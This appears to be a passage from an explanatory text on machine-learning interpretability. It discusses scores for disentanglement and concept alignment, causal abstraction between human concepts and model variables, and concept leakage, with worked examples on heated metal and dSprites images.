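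Many researchers replace the weighted sum with decision trees. *Steering Training Trajectories* trained them on 10,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. Trees can easily handle c³, but they can just as easily handle a variable that reverses the upper half of the colour scale, so this version no longer tests D2.

LatentVerse also reports the *mutual information gap*, or MIG, which *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* lists as another option for D1. For each factor, MIG takes the two variables that carry the most information about it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is therefore low when two variables carry the same information about a factor. For example, V1 = 1 − c and V6 = 3c both determine colour completely, so the gap for colour is zero, even though alignment allows both to be named "colour".

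### A rank correlation for D2

Since most scores reveal little about the shape of a response, *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* proposes measuring D2 separately. A program sets one concept to two different values and leaves the others alone. It then records the squared distance between the two concept values and the squared distance between the average readings they produce. It repeats this for many pairs of values and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The result is 1 if both lists have the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

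This can penalise a variable that D2 accepts. Suppose concept values of 0, 1 and 3 produce readings of 0, 10 and 11. The readings always rise with the concept, so D2 holds, but the distances have different orders:

| Concept values | Squared distance | Rank | Readings | Squared distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
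| 0 and 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 and 11 | 121 | 3 |

The ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is

1 − 6 · (1² + 1² + 0²) / (3 · (3² − 1)) = 0.5

The score requires larger steps in the concept to produce larger steps in the reading, whereas D2 requires only that the reading keep moving in one direction. Even a mild curve lowers the score. For example, readings of 0, 1 and 4 for concept values of 0, 1 and 2 score about 0.87.

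A perfect score for a single variable guarantees a monotonic response at the tested values. Of any three concept values, the lowest and the highest are furthest apart. If the distances between the variable's readings follow the same order, those two values also produce the readings that are furthest apart, so the reading for the middle value must lie between them.

For one variable, it would be simpler to compute the rank correlation between the readings and the concept values. This is 1 or −1 exactly when the response is strictly monotonic at the tested values, so the example would score 1. But the version with distances also works when several variables encode one concept together.

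### Testing the scores themselves

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, checked several scores on variables they built from formulas, much like V1 to V6. They trained no encoder, so any wrong result came from the score, not from a badly trained model. Most of their tests used 1,000 samples and five factors.

A widely used score, the *mean correlation coefficient* or MCC, pairs each factor with one variable to make the correlations as high as possible, then averages them. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC reached 0.97 for variables that mixed them, while DCI was low for variables that had recovered every factor separately. So on data like the car's, a high MCC would be little evidence that the variables match the factors, and a low DCI might reflect the data rather than the model.

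DCI also gave a perfect disentanglement score when nine of ten factors had disappeared from the variables. The score measures whether each variable has a single factor, so it doesn't detect factors that have no variable. Proposition 1 has the same gap on a smaller scale. Sometimes a missing factor is harmless. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so a model that records current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. Joshi and colleagues found that none of the scores could distinguish such an omission from a real loss of information.

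Another problem is that with many variables and few images, some variable will match by accident. For m random variables and n images, the expected MCC is on the order of √(2 · ln m / n). With 1,000 variables, that is about 0.37 for 100 images and about 0.04 for 10,000 images.

None of the scores, including T-MEX (a 2025 score based on conditional independence), passed all the tests. R² was the most robust of the three main scores. It measures how well a weighted sum of all the variables predicts each factor, but it can't tell a separate variable from a mixture, so it is little use for deciding on names.

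### OMES

In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) proposed a score called Overlap Multiple Encoding Scores (OMES), which needs neither regression nor trees. OMES uses pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, so it is the closest of these scores to changing one concept and watching the model.

Take many pairs in which only the colour differs. A variable for size has the same reading for both images of a pair, so its first and second readings have a correlation of 1. A variable for colour has two unrelated readings, with a correlation near 0. OMES calculates

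S = 1 − |correlation|

for each variable and factor, after discarding variables that hardly vary at all. For V1, V2, V3 and V6, with colours and sizes spread evenly, this gives:

| Factor that differs | V1 | V2 | V3 | V6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Size | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

V3 gets 0.5 twice because half of its variation comes from the factor that the two images share.

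The *overlap score* then compares each variable's values with a perfect pattern, which has a 1 for one factor and 0 for the rest. The *multiple encoding score* does the same for each factor across the variables. Both equal 1 minus the average difference from the perfect pattern. The program can pool the results by taking the best match or the average. OMES is a weighted mean of the two scores over all factors.

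With equal weights and the best match, OMES gives V1 and V2 together a score of 1. V1 and V6 together score only 0.5, because neither represents size. Adding V3 to V1 and V2 lowers the score to 0.92, but so does adding the harmless copy V6, so the table of S values is needed to tell the two cases apart. OMES also gives V4 = (c − 0.5)² the full score, because S shows whether a variable responds to colour but not how.

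Dapueto and colleagues compared OMES with other scores on 5,400 existing models, trained on three synthetic collections with six methods, six settings and 50 random starts. OMES ranked the models much as DCI and MIG did. Its table of S values also showed where a model went wrong. In one model trained without labels, shape and orientation shared a variable, and each position was spread over several variables.

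### From drawings to photographs

Dapueto and colleagues then tested whether variables learned from synthetic images still work on photographs. For each training collection, they trained 20 models on pairs of images that differed in one factor. They ran the models on new images and used decision trees to predict each property, first from all the variables and then from only the variable that OMES had matched to that property.

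One set of photographs, based on the COIL-100 collection, shows 100 objects on a turntable against a black background. The other, RGB-D Objects, shows household objects with real backgrounds and partly hidden views. Some average accuracies before any further training were:

| Training images → test images | Property (number of values) | All variables | One variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites → coloured dSprites | Horizontal position (32) | 76.3% | 74.9% |
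| Coloured dSprites → COIL | Size (9) | 38.6% | 33.2% |
| Coloured dSprites → COIL | Object (100) | 23.3% | 13.4% |
| Coloured dSprites → RGB-D | Camera height (4) | 63.7% | 48.6% |
| Coloured dSprites → RGB-D | Category (51) | 86.4% | 36.7% |

The last column matters most for name transfer, because a name has to belong to a particular variable. The result for horizontal position barely changed with the move to coloured drawings, and the result for size dropped only a little when the trees could use just one variable. The model's variables together contained enough information to identify most household objects, but no single variable could be called "category", partly because 51 unordered categories don't fit naturally on one scale. Results for the object's viewing angle, which a model can't learn from flat drawings, stayed near chance in both sets of photographs.

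Further training on the new images, without labels, mostly improved the predictions made from all the variables together. For the objects in COIL, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 44.2% with all the variables, but only from 13.4% to 13.5% with one. The model had learned more about the objects, but no variable had become easier to name. When Dapueto and colleagues moved models from black-and-white silhouettes of the COIL objects to the full photographs, further training cut the DCI score from 10.4% to 5.1%, which contradicts their conclusion that it never does harm.

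On RGB-D Objects, the models trained on coloured dSprites had an overlap score of 35.7%. This is only slightly above 33.3%, the score that a model would get with three factors if all its variables responded fully to every factor. Uncontrolled properties may have contributed to the low score. If the lighting also changes between two photographs that are supposed to differ only in camera height, OMES attributes the effect of the lighting to camera height.

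### How many settings a match takes

A program can draw annotated images with almost no effort, but someone matching a model to her own concepts has to supply the examples herself. Without alignment, ℓ yes-or-no concepts can take up to 2^ℓ examples instead of about ℓ, because the model can assign codes to the combinations of concepts in any order. Seven concepts have 128 combinations, and someone who knows the codes for 100 of them may still not know which code belongs to which of the other 28.

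If the model is aligned and free of noise, she can manage with even fewer than ℓ. Changing one concept at a time takes eight settings for seven concepts, namely a starting point and one change for each. If she changes several at once, four are enough:

| Setting | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
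| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Each concept changes from its value in setting 1 in a different combination of the other three settings. If a variable's values across the four settings are 1, 0, 1, 0, it changed in settings 2 and 4, and only E changed in exactly those settings. She therefore names the variable E. The variable fell when E was switched on, so she also knows that its scale is reversed.

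Three settings can identify at most three concepts. The first setting is the starting point, and a variable can change or stay the same in each of the other two, which gives only three patterns that include a change. A fourth setting raises the limit to 2³ − 1 = 7. In general, r settings can identify up to 2^(r−1) − 1 concepts, so eleven would be enough for 1,023.

The shortcut requires concepts that she can combine freely, which rules out "square" and "heart" for a single object. With noise, she would have to repeat each setting and average the readings. The shortcut also assumes that the model is aligned and gives her no way to check this. For example, a variable that switches on whenever A or B is present changes in settings 3 and 4, just as C does, so she would name it C. Changing one concept at a time would have shown that it responds to A and B but not to C.

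## A heated metal whose colour depends on its temperature

A person can change the colour of a drawn object without changing its size. A piece of metal that changes colour as it gets hot is less convenient, because heating it also changes its colour, although painting it leaves its temperature alone. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* uses this metal as its example of concepts that cause one another. It writes the link as

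C ← f(T, N)

Here T is the temperature, C is the colour (earlier, C stood for the common causes), and N is anything else that affects the colour. The model has three internal variables. M1 holds the temperature in degrees Celsius, M3 holds it in degrees Fahrenheit, and M2 holds the colour.

The paper gives no numbers, so this example represents colour by an index that equals T/100 on bare metal, where T is the temperature in °C. The index is 6 at 600 °C and 8 at 800 °C. The paint withstands heat and can give the metal any colour on this scale.

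The example only works if the input shows temperature and colour separately. In an ordinary photograph, metal at 600 degrees with the right paint could look just like bare metal at 800 degrees, and M1 would have the same value for both. So suppose each input combines a photograph with an infrared image.

### Heating, painting and doing both

The person starts with bare metal at 600 degrees. She can heat it, paint it, or heat it while using paint to keep its colour at 6:

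| Intervention | M1 (°C) | M3 (°F) | M2 (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 1112 | 6 |
| Heat to 800 | 800 | 1472 | 8 |
| Paint to colour 8 | 600 | 1112 | 8 |
| Heat to 800, hold colour at 6 | 800 | 1472 | 6 |

Heating the metal changes all three variables, because its colour changes with its temperature, while painting it changes only M2. When she sets both concepts, do(C = 6) cuts the link from temperature to colour, so M1 and M3 depend on the temperature and M2 depends on the colour.

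The naming rule that worked for the drawing fails here because M2 changes when either knob is turned. M2 should still be called "colour", since heating the metal changes its colour and a colour variable should change too. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* therefore treats the causal link between temperature and colour as part of what the concepts mean. If changing one concept also changes others, a similar change must occur in the model.

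On bare metal, M2 always equals M1/100, so she needs the paint to tell the two variables apart.

### Heating the metal without changing its colour

Suppose that another model has a mixed variable instead of M2:

M2′ = C + T/100

| Intervention | M2 = C | M2′ = C + T/100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 |
| Heat to 800 | 8 | 16 |
| Paint to colour 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Heat to 800, hold colour at 6 | 6 | 14 |

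M2 and M2′ both rise when she heats the metal and when she paints it, so a response table that records only which variables move, and in which direction, has the same entries for both. The entries differ only when she heats the metal and holds its colour at 6, which leaves M2 at 6 but raises M2′ from 12 to 14.

If she keeps the exact readings, she may notice the problem sooner. The heated metal and the painted metal both have colour 8, but M2′ reads 16 for the heated one and 14 for the painted one. The comparison works because it also keeps the colour the same while the temperature differs. But it doesn't catch every mixture. Take

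M2″ = C + (T/100 − 6) · (T/100 − C)

The product is zero on bare metal, where T/100 equals C, and at 600 degrees, where T/100 equals 6. M2″ therefore equals the colour after any amount of heating, and after any painting at 600 degrees. But if she heats the metal to 800 and holds its colour at 6, M2″ becomes 6 + 2 · 2 = 10. The extra term responds to hot metal whose colour doesn't match its temperature. A model that inspects parts for paint might compute such a term.

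So when one concept causes another, she has to hold the effect fixed while she changes the cause, as well as changing the concepts one at a time. If she doesn't know which concepts affect which, she has to try every pair. With ten concepts, holding each one fixed while changing each of the other nine takes 90 tests, and combinations of three or more would add to that. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* says that name transfer can succeed in this setting if not too many factors change at a time, so making the test more thorough can make it harder for a person to follow.

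The joint test can also be too strict. If the developers trained the model only on bare metal, its training pictures never showed metal at 800 degrees with the colour of metal at 600. C and the average of C and T/100 were equal in every picture, so training did not favour learning C over learning the average. A failed test then correctly shows that the name "colour" is unsafe for painted metal, but the name may still work well for bare metal.

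EMPIDA, the measure of how far other factors can push a variable, would in principle detect M2′ because it already compares joint interventions. If temperatures are spread evenly between 600 and 800, M2′ averages 6 + 7 = 13 with the colour held at 6. Also forcing the temperature to 800 raises it to 14. The disagreement is therefore 1 for every colour, compared with zero for M2.

The journal version of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* nevertheless warns that no existing score suits entangled concepts. The data are probably part of the difficulty, since a dataset of bare metal contains only one colour for each temperature.

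### Naming variables in blocks

M1 and M3 both represent temperature, so she can treat them as a *block*, which is a group of variables that she matches and names together. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* defines *block-wise alignment* (Definition 8) by sorting the factors that the person understands into blocks that don't overlap, and doing the same with the named variables. Every block of variables must have the form

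M_J′ = μ_J′(G_Π(J′), N_J′)

J′ is a block of variables, Π(J′) is the block of factors that belongs to it, μ_J′ is the rule that turns the factors into readings, and N_J′ is noise. The two conditions for single variables, D1 and D2, have counterparts for blocks:

**D1.** Each block of variables depends on only one block of factors.

**D2.** Each rule can be simulated and is invertible on average over the noise, meaning that no two settings of the factors produce the same average readings.

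Variables may mix factors within a block, but not across blocks. This solves the problem with one-hot codes, because the person can give the variables for squares, ellipses and hearts the single name "shape".

Polar coordinates are another example. A model may record an object's distance from the centre and its angle instead of its horizontal and vertical position. An object 3 steps to the right and 4 steps up has a distance of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Moving it to 6 steps right changes the distance to about 7.2 and the angle to about 34 degrees. Moving it up or down also changes both numbers, so the pair can be called "position", but neither number can be called "horizontal position".

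Monotonicity no longer makes sense as a condition, because positions have no natural order from smallest to largest. Moving an object to the right lowers its angle if it is above the centre and raises it if it is below. The definition instead requires that the readings determine the position. For continuous variables, the conversion must also be smooth in both directions. Polar coordinates meet this requirement only if one leaves out the centre, where the angle is undefined, and the line where the angle jumps from 360 back to 0 degrees.

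Invertibility alone would allow rules that nobody can follow. For example, a model could record an object at x steps right and y steps up as the pair

(x² − y², 2xy)

As long as x is positive, every position has its own pair, so the position can be recovered exactly. An object at (3, 4) gets (−7, 24). One step to the right it gets (0, 32), and another step to the right gives (9, 40). Few people could predict the pair after the next step. This is a *conformal map*, which preserves angles, and the paper mentions such maps as invertible but possibly not simple to simulate. It accepts shifting, rotating and rescaling the coordinates.

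"Simulatable" replaces "monotonic" because it preserves the purpose of monotonicity, which was to let a person predict what a change will do. However, a program can no longer check the condition. According to the paper, whether a person can make the prediction depends on their knowledge and mental capacity, and the preprint suggests finding out through user studies.

This word is vague, and how it is read determines how much D1 rules out. If someone put all the factors in one block and all the variables in another, D1 would hold for any representation. Only D2 could then rule anything out, and an invertible scramble would fail D2 only because it isn't simulatable. The paper warns against blocks that combine unrelated concepts, such as "nose shape" and "sky colour", because a person would struggle to work out how the model had mixed them.

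For the metal, M1 and M3 form the temperature block and M2 forms the colour block. The definition allows causal links between blocks, but the paper requires the factors inside each block to be disentangled. Without this requirement, temperature and colour could share a block, and M1 and M2′ would together satisfy D1. They would also be invertible, since C = M2′ − M1/100.

Unlike the earlier definition, Definition 8 as written doesn't require every block of factors to have variables, because it omits the word "surjective". M1 and M3 alone would satisfy it, even if the model had no colour variable.

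### What Proposition 4 guarantees

By Proposition 4 of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, block-wise alignment has two consequences when concepts cause one another. Once a person has set one block of factors, changing any other block has no effect on the matching variables. If she sets the block to two different values, the matching variables differ on average.

Both parts follow from the definition. In an aligned model, M2 depends only on colour and noise, so temperature can affect M2 only by changing the colour, which it can't do while she holds the colour fixed. The same argument applies to M1 and M3, which stay at 800 and 1472 on metal at 800 degrees whatever paint she uses. The second part restates invertibility, since an invertible rule never gives the same average reading for two different colours.

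The proposition guarantees that heating won't change M2 only if she also controls the colour, which is why the joint intervention exposes M2′ and M2″. A variable can still behave as the proposition says without warranting a name. For example, a randomly shuffled colour scale would pass, because it depends only on colour and gives each colour a distinct reading.

### Whether the model must have the same causal links

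When she heats the metal, M2 changes because the picture has changed, so M1 doesn't have to affect M2 inside the model. But she might also want to change the model directly, without heating the metal, for instance by setting M1 to 800 and checking what happens to the other variables.

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* considers this case in Example 3. In the person's causal model, temperature affects colour. The machine's variables M1 and M2 are both correctly named but are not linked. With the numbers used so far, M1 = T and M2 = C. If she sets M1 to 800, M2 stays at 6, although any bare metal at 800 degrees would have colour 8.

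The paper describes the mismatch with a *causal abstraction*, a relation between two causal models in which intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Definition 9 writes this as a diagram with two routes from an intervention on the person's concepts to a result in the machine's variables:

- **Intervene, then translate.** Set the temperature to 800, use the person's causal model to work out the colour, and translate both into M1 and M2.
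- **Translate, then intervene.** Translate "temperature 800" into "M1 = 800", set M1 to that value, and let the machine's own causal model determine M2.

The diagram *commutes* if both routes always lead to the same probabilities for the machine's variables. Definition 9 requires this for every possible intervention on the person's concepts. In Example 3, the results are:

| Intervention | Intervene, then translate | Translate, then intervene |
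|---|---|---|
| Temperature to 800 | M1 = 800, M2 = 8 | M1 = 800, M2 = 6 |
| Colour to 8 | M1 = 600, M2 = 8 | M1 = 600, M2 = 8 |
| Temperature to 800, colour to 6 | M1 = 800, M2 = 6 | M1 = 800, M2 = 6 |

The routes differ only for heating, but the definition allows no differences. If the model also has M3, "temperature 800" translates into both M1 = 800 and M3 = 1472. Setting M1 alone would leave the model with two contradictory temperatures for the same piece of metal.

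Whether the links have to match depends on how she uses the names. If she only reads explanations of real inputs, "colour" is a good name for M2. But if she sets M1 to 800 to find out whether hotter metal would fail an inspection, the answer she gets is for hot metal of the wrong colour, even though every name is correct.

The paper first says that block-wise alignment is enough for name transfer when concepts cause one another. It later says that alignment is necessary but not sufficient if the machine's causal structure is very different from the person's. These claims seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the first is about someone who can heat the metal and show it to the model, and the second is about someone who can't tell what an intervention does to the input and has to rely on the model's variables.

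Finding out which links a model has is also hard. The paper suggests *causal discovery*, which infers causal links from data. On bare metal, however, M1 and M2 rise and fall together, so a discovery method would probably link them even if the network computes each one separately from the picture. In that case, setting M1 directly would show that there is no link.

### Models with causal links between concepts

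Concept-based models often resemble Example 3, because they compute each concept separately from the input. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) point out that correcting one concept in such a model has no effect on related concepts. Such a model's explanations can also mislead. If it attributes a lung cancer diagnosis to both "smoker" and "cough", a reader might conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer.

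Their own model arranges the concepts in a causal graph. It predicts concepts without causes from the input and computes every other concept as a weighted sum of its direct causes:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ · Vⱼ

A separate network chooses the weights θ for each input. For bare metal, a weight of 0.01 would give M2 = 0.01 · M1. Setting M1 to 800 would then change M2 to 8, as the person expects, and setting M2 to 8 would not change M1. This weight supplies the link from M1 to M2 that is missing in Example 3.

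The link can still be wrong for a particular input. Suppose the metal is at 600 degrees and is painted colour 8. The formula as printed has no constant term, so the model can match the colour only with a weight of 8/600, or about 0.0133. Setting M1 to 800 then raises M2 to 10.7, although the colour of real paint would stay at 8. De Felice and colleagues say they claim only to approximate the outcomes of the true equations, not to find the equations themselves.

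De Felice and colleagues build the graph by first running an algorithm that finds links between concepts in the data. It's often impossible to tell from the data which of two linked concepts is the cause, so a language model with access to background documents chooses the direction or removes the link. They query it ten times and use the most frequent answer. They report that their models are about as accurate as standard ones and that correcting a concept improves the predictions of the concepts it affects. But the graph reflects the causal claims in the documents, and a given user may believe different ones.

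Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, study links from concepts to the output, not those between concepts. Their model represents each concept as a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present. To measure a concept's effect, they change its vector, keep those of all other concepts fixed, and compare the outputs. They also use such comparisons in training, so that only concepts present in the input affect the answer.

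When concepts are linked, changing one while holding the others fixed answers a narrower question than a person may have in mind. A model might decide from colour alone whether metal is safe to touch. Changing its temperature variable while holding the colour fixed would not change its answer, so the test would find that temperature has no effect. Yet heating bare metal would change the answer, because it would change the colour. Rountree and colleagues avoid a contradiction by restricting their claims to effects inside the model, but a reader could easily take "temperature has no effect" as a statement about metal.

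The method can also create combinations that never occur. In one task, a model controls an aircraft that follows another, and its concepts include "climb" and "dive", which cannot occur together. When "climb" is present, the training inserts a version of "dive" and penalises any change in the output. No real flight exists to show what the correct output would be.

Causal links can also help with naming. CausalBridge, the method that Zhang and colleagues used on the car's data channels, starts with a few variables that already have names. It places each unnamed variable in a space of meanings, at a position that fits its causal links to the named ones, and the language model puts that position into words. For the metal, knowing that temperature affects an unnamed variable would make "colour" a reasonable guess, but "length" would fit as well, because metals expand when heated. Painting the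 metal would show which name is right, because paint changes the metal's colour but not its length.

### Testing causal abstractions in neural networks

Researchers who test causal abstractions in neural networks usually start with a simple, human-readable causal model and treat it as a hypothesis about the network. *Causal abstraction* then usually means that the simple model is an abstraction of the network. Definition 9 reverses the wording and calls the machine's causal model an abstraction of the person's.

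The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. For the metal, a researcher would run the network on bare metal at 600 degrees and again at 800. She would then repeat the 600-degree run with M1 set to its value from the 800-degree run, and compare the output with the simple causal model's prediction. If the causal model predicts the colour for 800 degrees, the network in Example 3 fails the test.

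Researchers can also train a network to pass this kind of test. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) distinguishes testing a causal model in this way from *interchange intervention training*, which changes the network until it behaves as the causal model predicts. A researcher must supply the causal model in both cases, whereas the paper's own method has a learner predict the effects of interventions without being told how the network is organised. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers in natural language, describes interchange intervention training as a way to make a student network copy its teacher's internal steps as well as its answers. For name transfer, such training could put a person's causal links into a model, but it would not show which links the model had before.

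A simple causal model may also leave out distinctions that matter. Suppose the person has only the concepts "hot" and "cold", and calls metal hot at 500 degrees or above. "Make it hot" could mean 600 degrees and colour 6, or 800 degrees and colour 8, so the intervention has no single correct result. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) extends the theory to translations that lose information in this way.

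Another difficulty is that a network may not keep a concept in any particular group of units. In one standard task, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. Earlier researchers failed to match groups of units directly to the steps of a simple algorithm for this task. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the algorithm matches the network if one translates the activations into new variables before grouping them.

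Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, a network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it solves. They assume, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. The translation, rather than the network, can then in effect run the algorithm. It identifies the input from the activations, works out what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and chooses new activations that produce that output.

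Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They trained small networks on the task with two pairs and measured accuracy as how often an edited network gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. With translations that only form weighted sums of the units, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer. With flexible non-linear translations, it was nearly perfect in every layer for the two algorithms that compare the objects, and it exceeded 80% even for an untrained network with random weights. On a different task, it reached 100% for untrained language models.

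The proof shows that a suitable translation exists, but it does not show that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A third algorithm, which only copies the first object before computing the answer, stayed near 50% with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear translation was too small for it. They also found that simpler translations became more accurate as training went on, so a match that needs only a simple translation may still be evidence that the network has learned something.

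The requirement in Definition 8 that the translation be "simulatable" helps prevent such empty matches when the names apply directly to the network's own variables, since nobody can run a deep non-linear network in their head. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that earlier definitions of causal abstraction do not require a translation people can follow. But with a concept explainer, alignment covers only the step from the person's concepts to the extracted variables Ĥ. The extracted "temperature" could therefore follow the real temperature exactly and in the simplest possible way, even if all the computing needed to produce it happened during extraction.

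## Labelled concepts that carry extra information

A developer who wants a temperature variable can train it on inputs labelled with thermometer readings, instead of searching a finished model for one. The variable then has a name from the start. A concept-based model whose named variables are trained this way is called a *concept bottleneck model*.

Labels specify what a variable should do only on the labelled inputs, and often only roughly. Suppose a model that tells cats from dogs has a variable for "tail", and any value above 0.5 counts as yes. Its value is 0.9 for dogs with tails, 0.8 for cats with tails, and 0.1 for animals without tails. These values match every label, but they also distinguish dogs from cats when the animal has a tail. If the last step of the model uses this difference, the explanation will include the tail as the reason for answering "dog", even though the cats have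 tails too.

*Concept leakage* is information in a named variable that does not belong to the concept it is named after. The journal version of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* calls training on concept labels "no panacea" for this reason, and adds that concept accuracy, the usual check, does not detect leakage. The cats and dogs example comes from Havasi and colleagues (2022), who attributed leakage to continuous readings, since a yes-or-no concept needs only two values and a variable with more values can carry extra information. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* instead attributes leakage to the variable's dependence on something other than its concept. These explanations are compatible, because the additional values let the variable carry other information and training can make it do so.

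Leakage can also appear when the inputs change. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) trained two variables on labelled images of handwritten 4s and 5s. The variables then helped sort the other eight digits into even and odd significantly better than guessing. One possible reason is that a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a high reading for "4" suggests an odd digit. That reading is reasonable if the variable's name means "looks like a 4", but it is leakage if the name means "is a 4".

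According to Marconato and colleagues, more labels for 4s and 5s would not help. The digits a model has seen and those it hasn't are statistically dependent, so the better the variables match the seen digits, the more information they carry about the unseen ones.

### Shape and size variables that reveal position

Marconato and colleagues tested for leakage with dSprites, the collection of white shapes on a black background. The experiment goes like this:

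1. Train variables for shape and size on labelled images in which the object is always in the centre.
2. Freeze the variables so that later training cannot change them.
3. Take new images with the object near the top-right or bottom-left border, and label each image with the nearer corner.
4. Train a classifier to predict the corner from the shape and size variables alone.

The corner depends only on position, so the classifier would perform at chance if the variables encoded only shape and size. When the variables also leak information about position, it performs better than chance.

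A small example shows how this can happen. Let the position p be 0 in the centre, 1 at the top right and −1 at the bottom left, and suppose the model has learned the size variable

M = s + 0.3p

In training, p is always 0, so M equals the size s and no number of size labels can reveal the extra term. Near the borders, with sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, M runs from 0.3 to 1.3 at the top right and from −0.3 to 0.7 at the bottom left. A reading below 0.3 therefore means the bottom left, and one above 0.7 means the top right. Together, these cases make up 60% of the images. Guessing is right for half of the other 40%, so a classifier can reach 80% accuracy.

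Anyone able to vary the position would have noticed the extra term as soon as they did. Leakage occurs in this example even though size and position are independent, so it does not require the statistical dependence that Marconato and colleagues use to explain the digits case.

### How GlanceNets refuse unfamiliar inputs

Marconato and colleagues treat leakage as a result of using a model on inputs unlike its training data. Their models, GlanceNets, are designed to recognise and reject such inputs. A GlanceNet has a classifier, an encoder that turns an image into variables, and a decoder that redraws the image from those variables.

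Training rewards accurate redrawing, correct classification and agreement with the concept labels. It also draws the variables for each class towards a typical point, the class's *prototype*. Once trained, the model checks each new input in two ways:

- **Distance.** It rejects the input if its variables are too far from the prototypes.
- **Redrawing.** It rejects the input if the redrawn image differs too much from the original.

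The model uses its training data to estimate the limit on distance. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because its distance exceeds the limit and an 8 because the model redraws it poorly.

For the leaky size variable, the second check may be the one that matters. The variable is 0.8 for a medium-sized object (s = 0.5) at the top right, which is a normal value for a large object in the centre. But a decoder that has only drawn centred objects would probably redraw the object in the centre, and the mismatch with the original image would be obvious.

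Marconato and colleagues report that these checks are very effective against leakage. However, rejecting an input does not change the variable, which would still equal s + 0.3p. The checks restrict the name "size" to the inputs for which it is correct. They also do not prevent leakage in the "tail" variable, because it occurs on ordinary cats and dogs.

### A definition of leakage

The 2023 framework measures leakage by how much the named variables help to predict something they should know nothing about. Let G₋ be the factors that the named variables M should not encode, such as position, and let Y be a label that depends only on G₋. For a model without noise, Definition 7 of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* amounts to

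Λ = max over q of E[log q(Y | M)] − max over r of E[log r(Y)]

Here q is a classifier that takes the named variables as input, and r is one that has no input and predicts only from how common each label is. Each term is the average logarithm of the probability that the best classifier of that kind gives to the correct label.

In the example with the corners, r can do no better than a probability of 1/2 for each corner. With logarithms to base 2, its average is −1. The classifier q is certain for 60% of the images, which contribute 0, and gives a probability of 1/2 for the other 40%, so its average is −0.4. The leakage is therefore

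Λ = −0.4 − (−1) = 0.6 bits

The images have to come from interventions on G₋. If most hearts were at the top right, even a variable that encoded only shape would help to predict the corner, and Λ would wrongly count this as leakage.

Proposition 2 gives the bounds

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G₋; Y)

where I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The upper bound holds because the named variables cannot reveal more about the label than the factors that determine it. For the corners, this limit is 1 bit. The lower bound is what the variables reveal about the label, and without noise Λ equals it exactly, which is 0.6 bits here.

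By Proposition 3, Λ is zero if M contains no information about G₋. Aligned variables meet this condition because, under D1, each can depend only on its own factor. If the size variable were M = s, for example, moving the object would not change it, and it would contain no information about the corner. Aligned variables therefore don't leak, but the absence of a leak doesn't prove alignment, since the variable's scale may be shuffled, for instance.

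### Why one clean result does not clear a variable

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* also claims that Λ can be zero only if M contains no information about G₋, which is the converse of Proposition 3. If this were true, a developer could show that her variables have no leakage by training one classifier that fails to predict G₋ from M.

The claim rests on the *data-processing inequality*, by which processing a quantity cannot add information to it. The paper uses it to conclude that I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G₋). But M can be informative about Y only through G₋, because Y depends on nothing else. The inequality therefore runs the other way:

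I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G₋)

Two coin tosses give a counterexample. The first places an object on the left or the right, and the second places it at the top or the bottom. Together they form G₋. Let the label Y be "left or right", and suppose a variable M that is meant to represent size reveals whether the object is at the top or the bottom. M carries no information about the label, so Λ = 0, although M contains one full bit about the position. If someone uses M for a task that depends on top and bottom, the leakage is 1 bit.

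Variables can also leak information about a label jointly, even when no single variable does. Suppose a "shape" variable reveals whether an object is on the left or right, a "size" variable reveals whether it is at the top or bottom, and the label marks whether it is in either the top right or bottom left corner. Either variable alone leaves the chance of guessing the label at 50%, but the two together determine it.

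The conclusion would follow only if the label identified G₋ completely, for example by naming the quarter of the image that contains the object. Predicting the label would then be the same as predicting G₋. But the developer would have to list everything the variables should not encode, and may not have thought of the factor that leaks. The journal version repeats the faulty step. Proposition 3 does not depend on it, so the result that aligned variables don't leak still holds.

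### Two leakage scores

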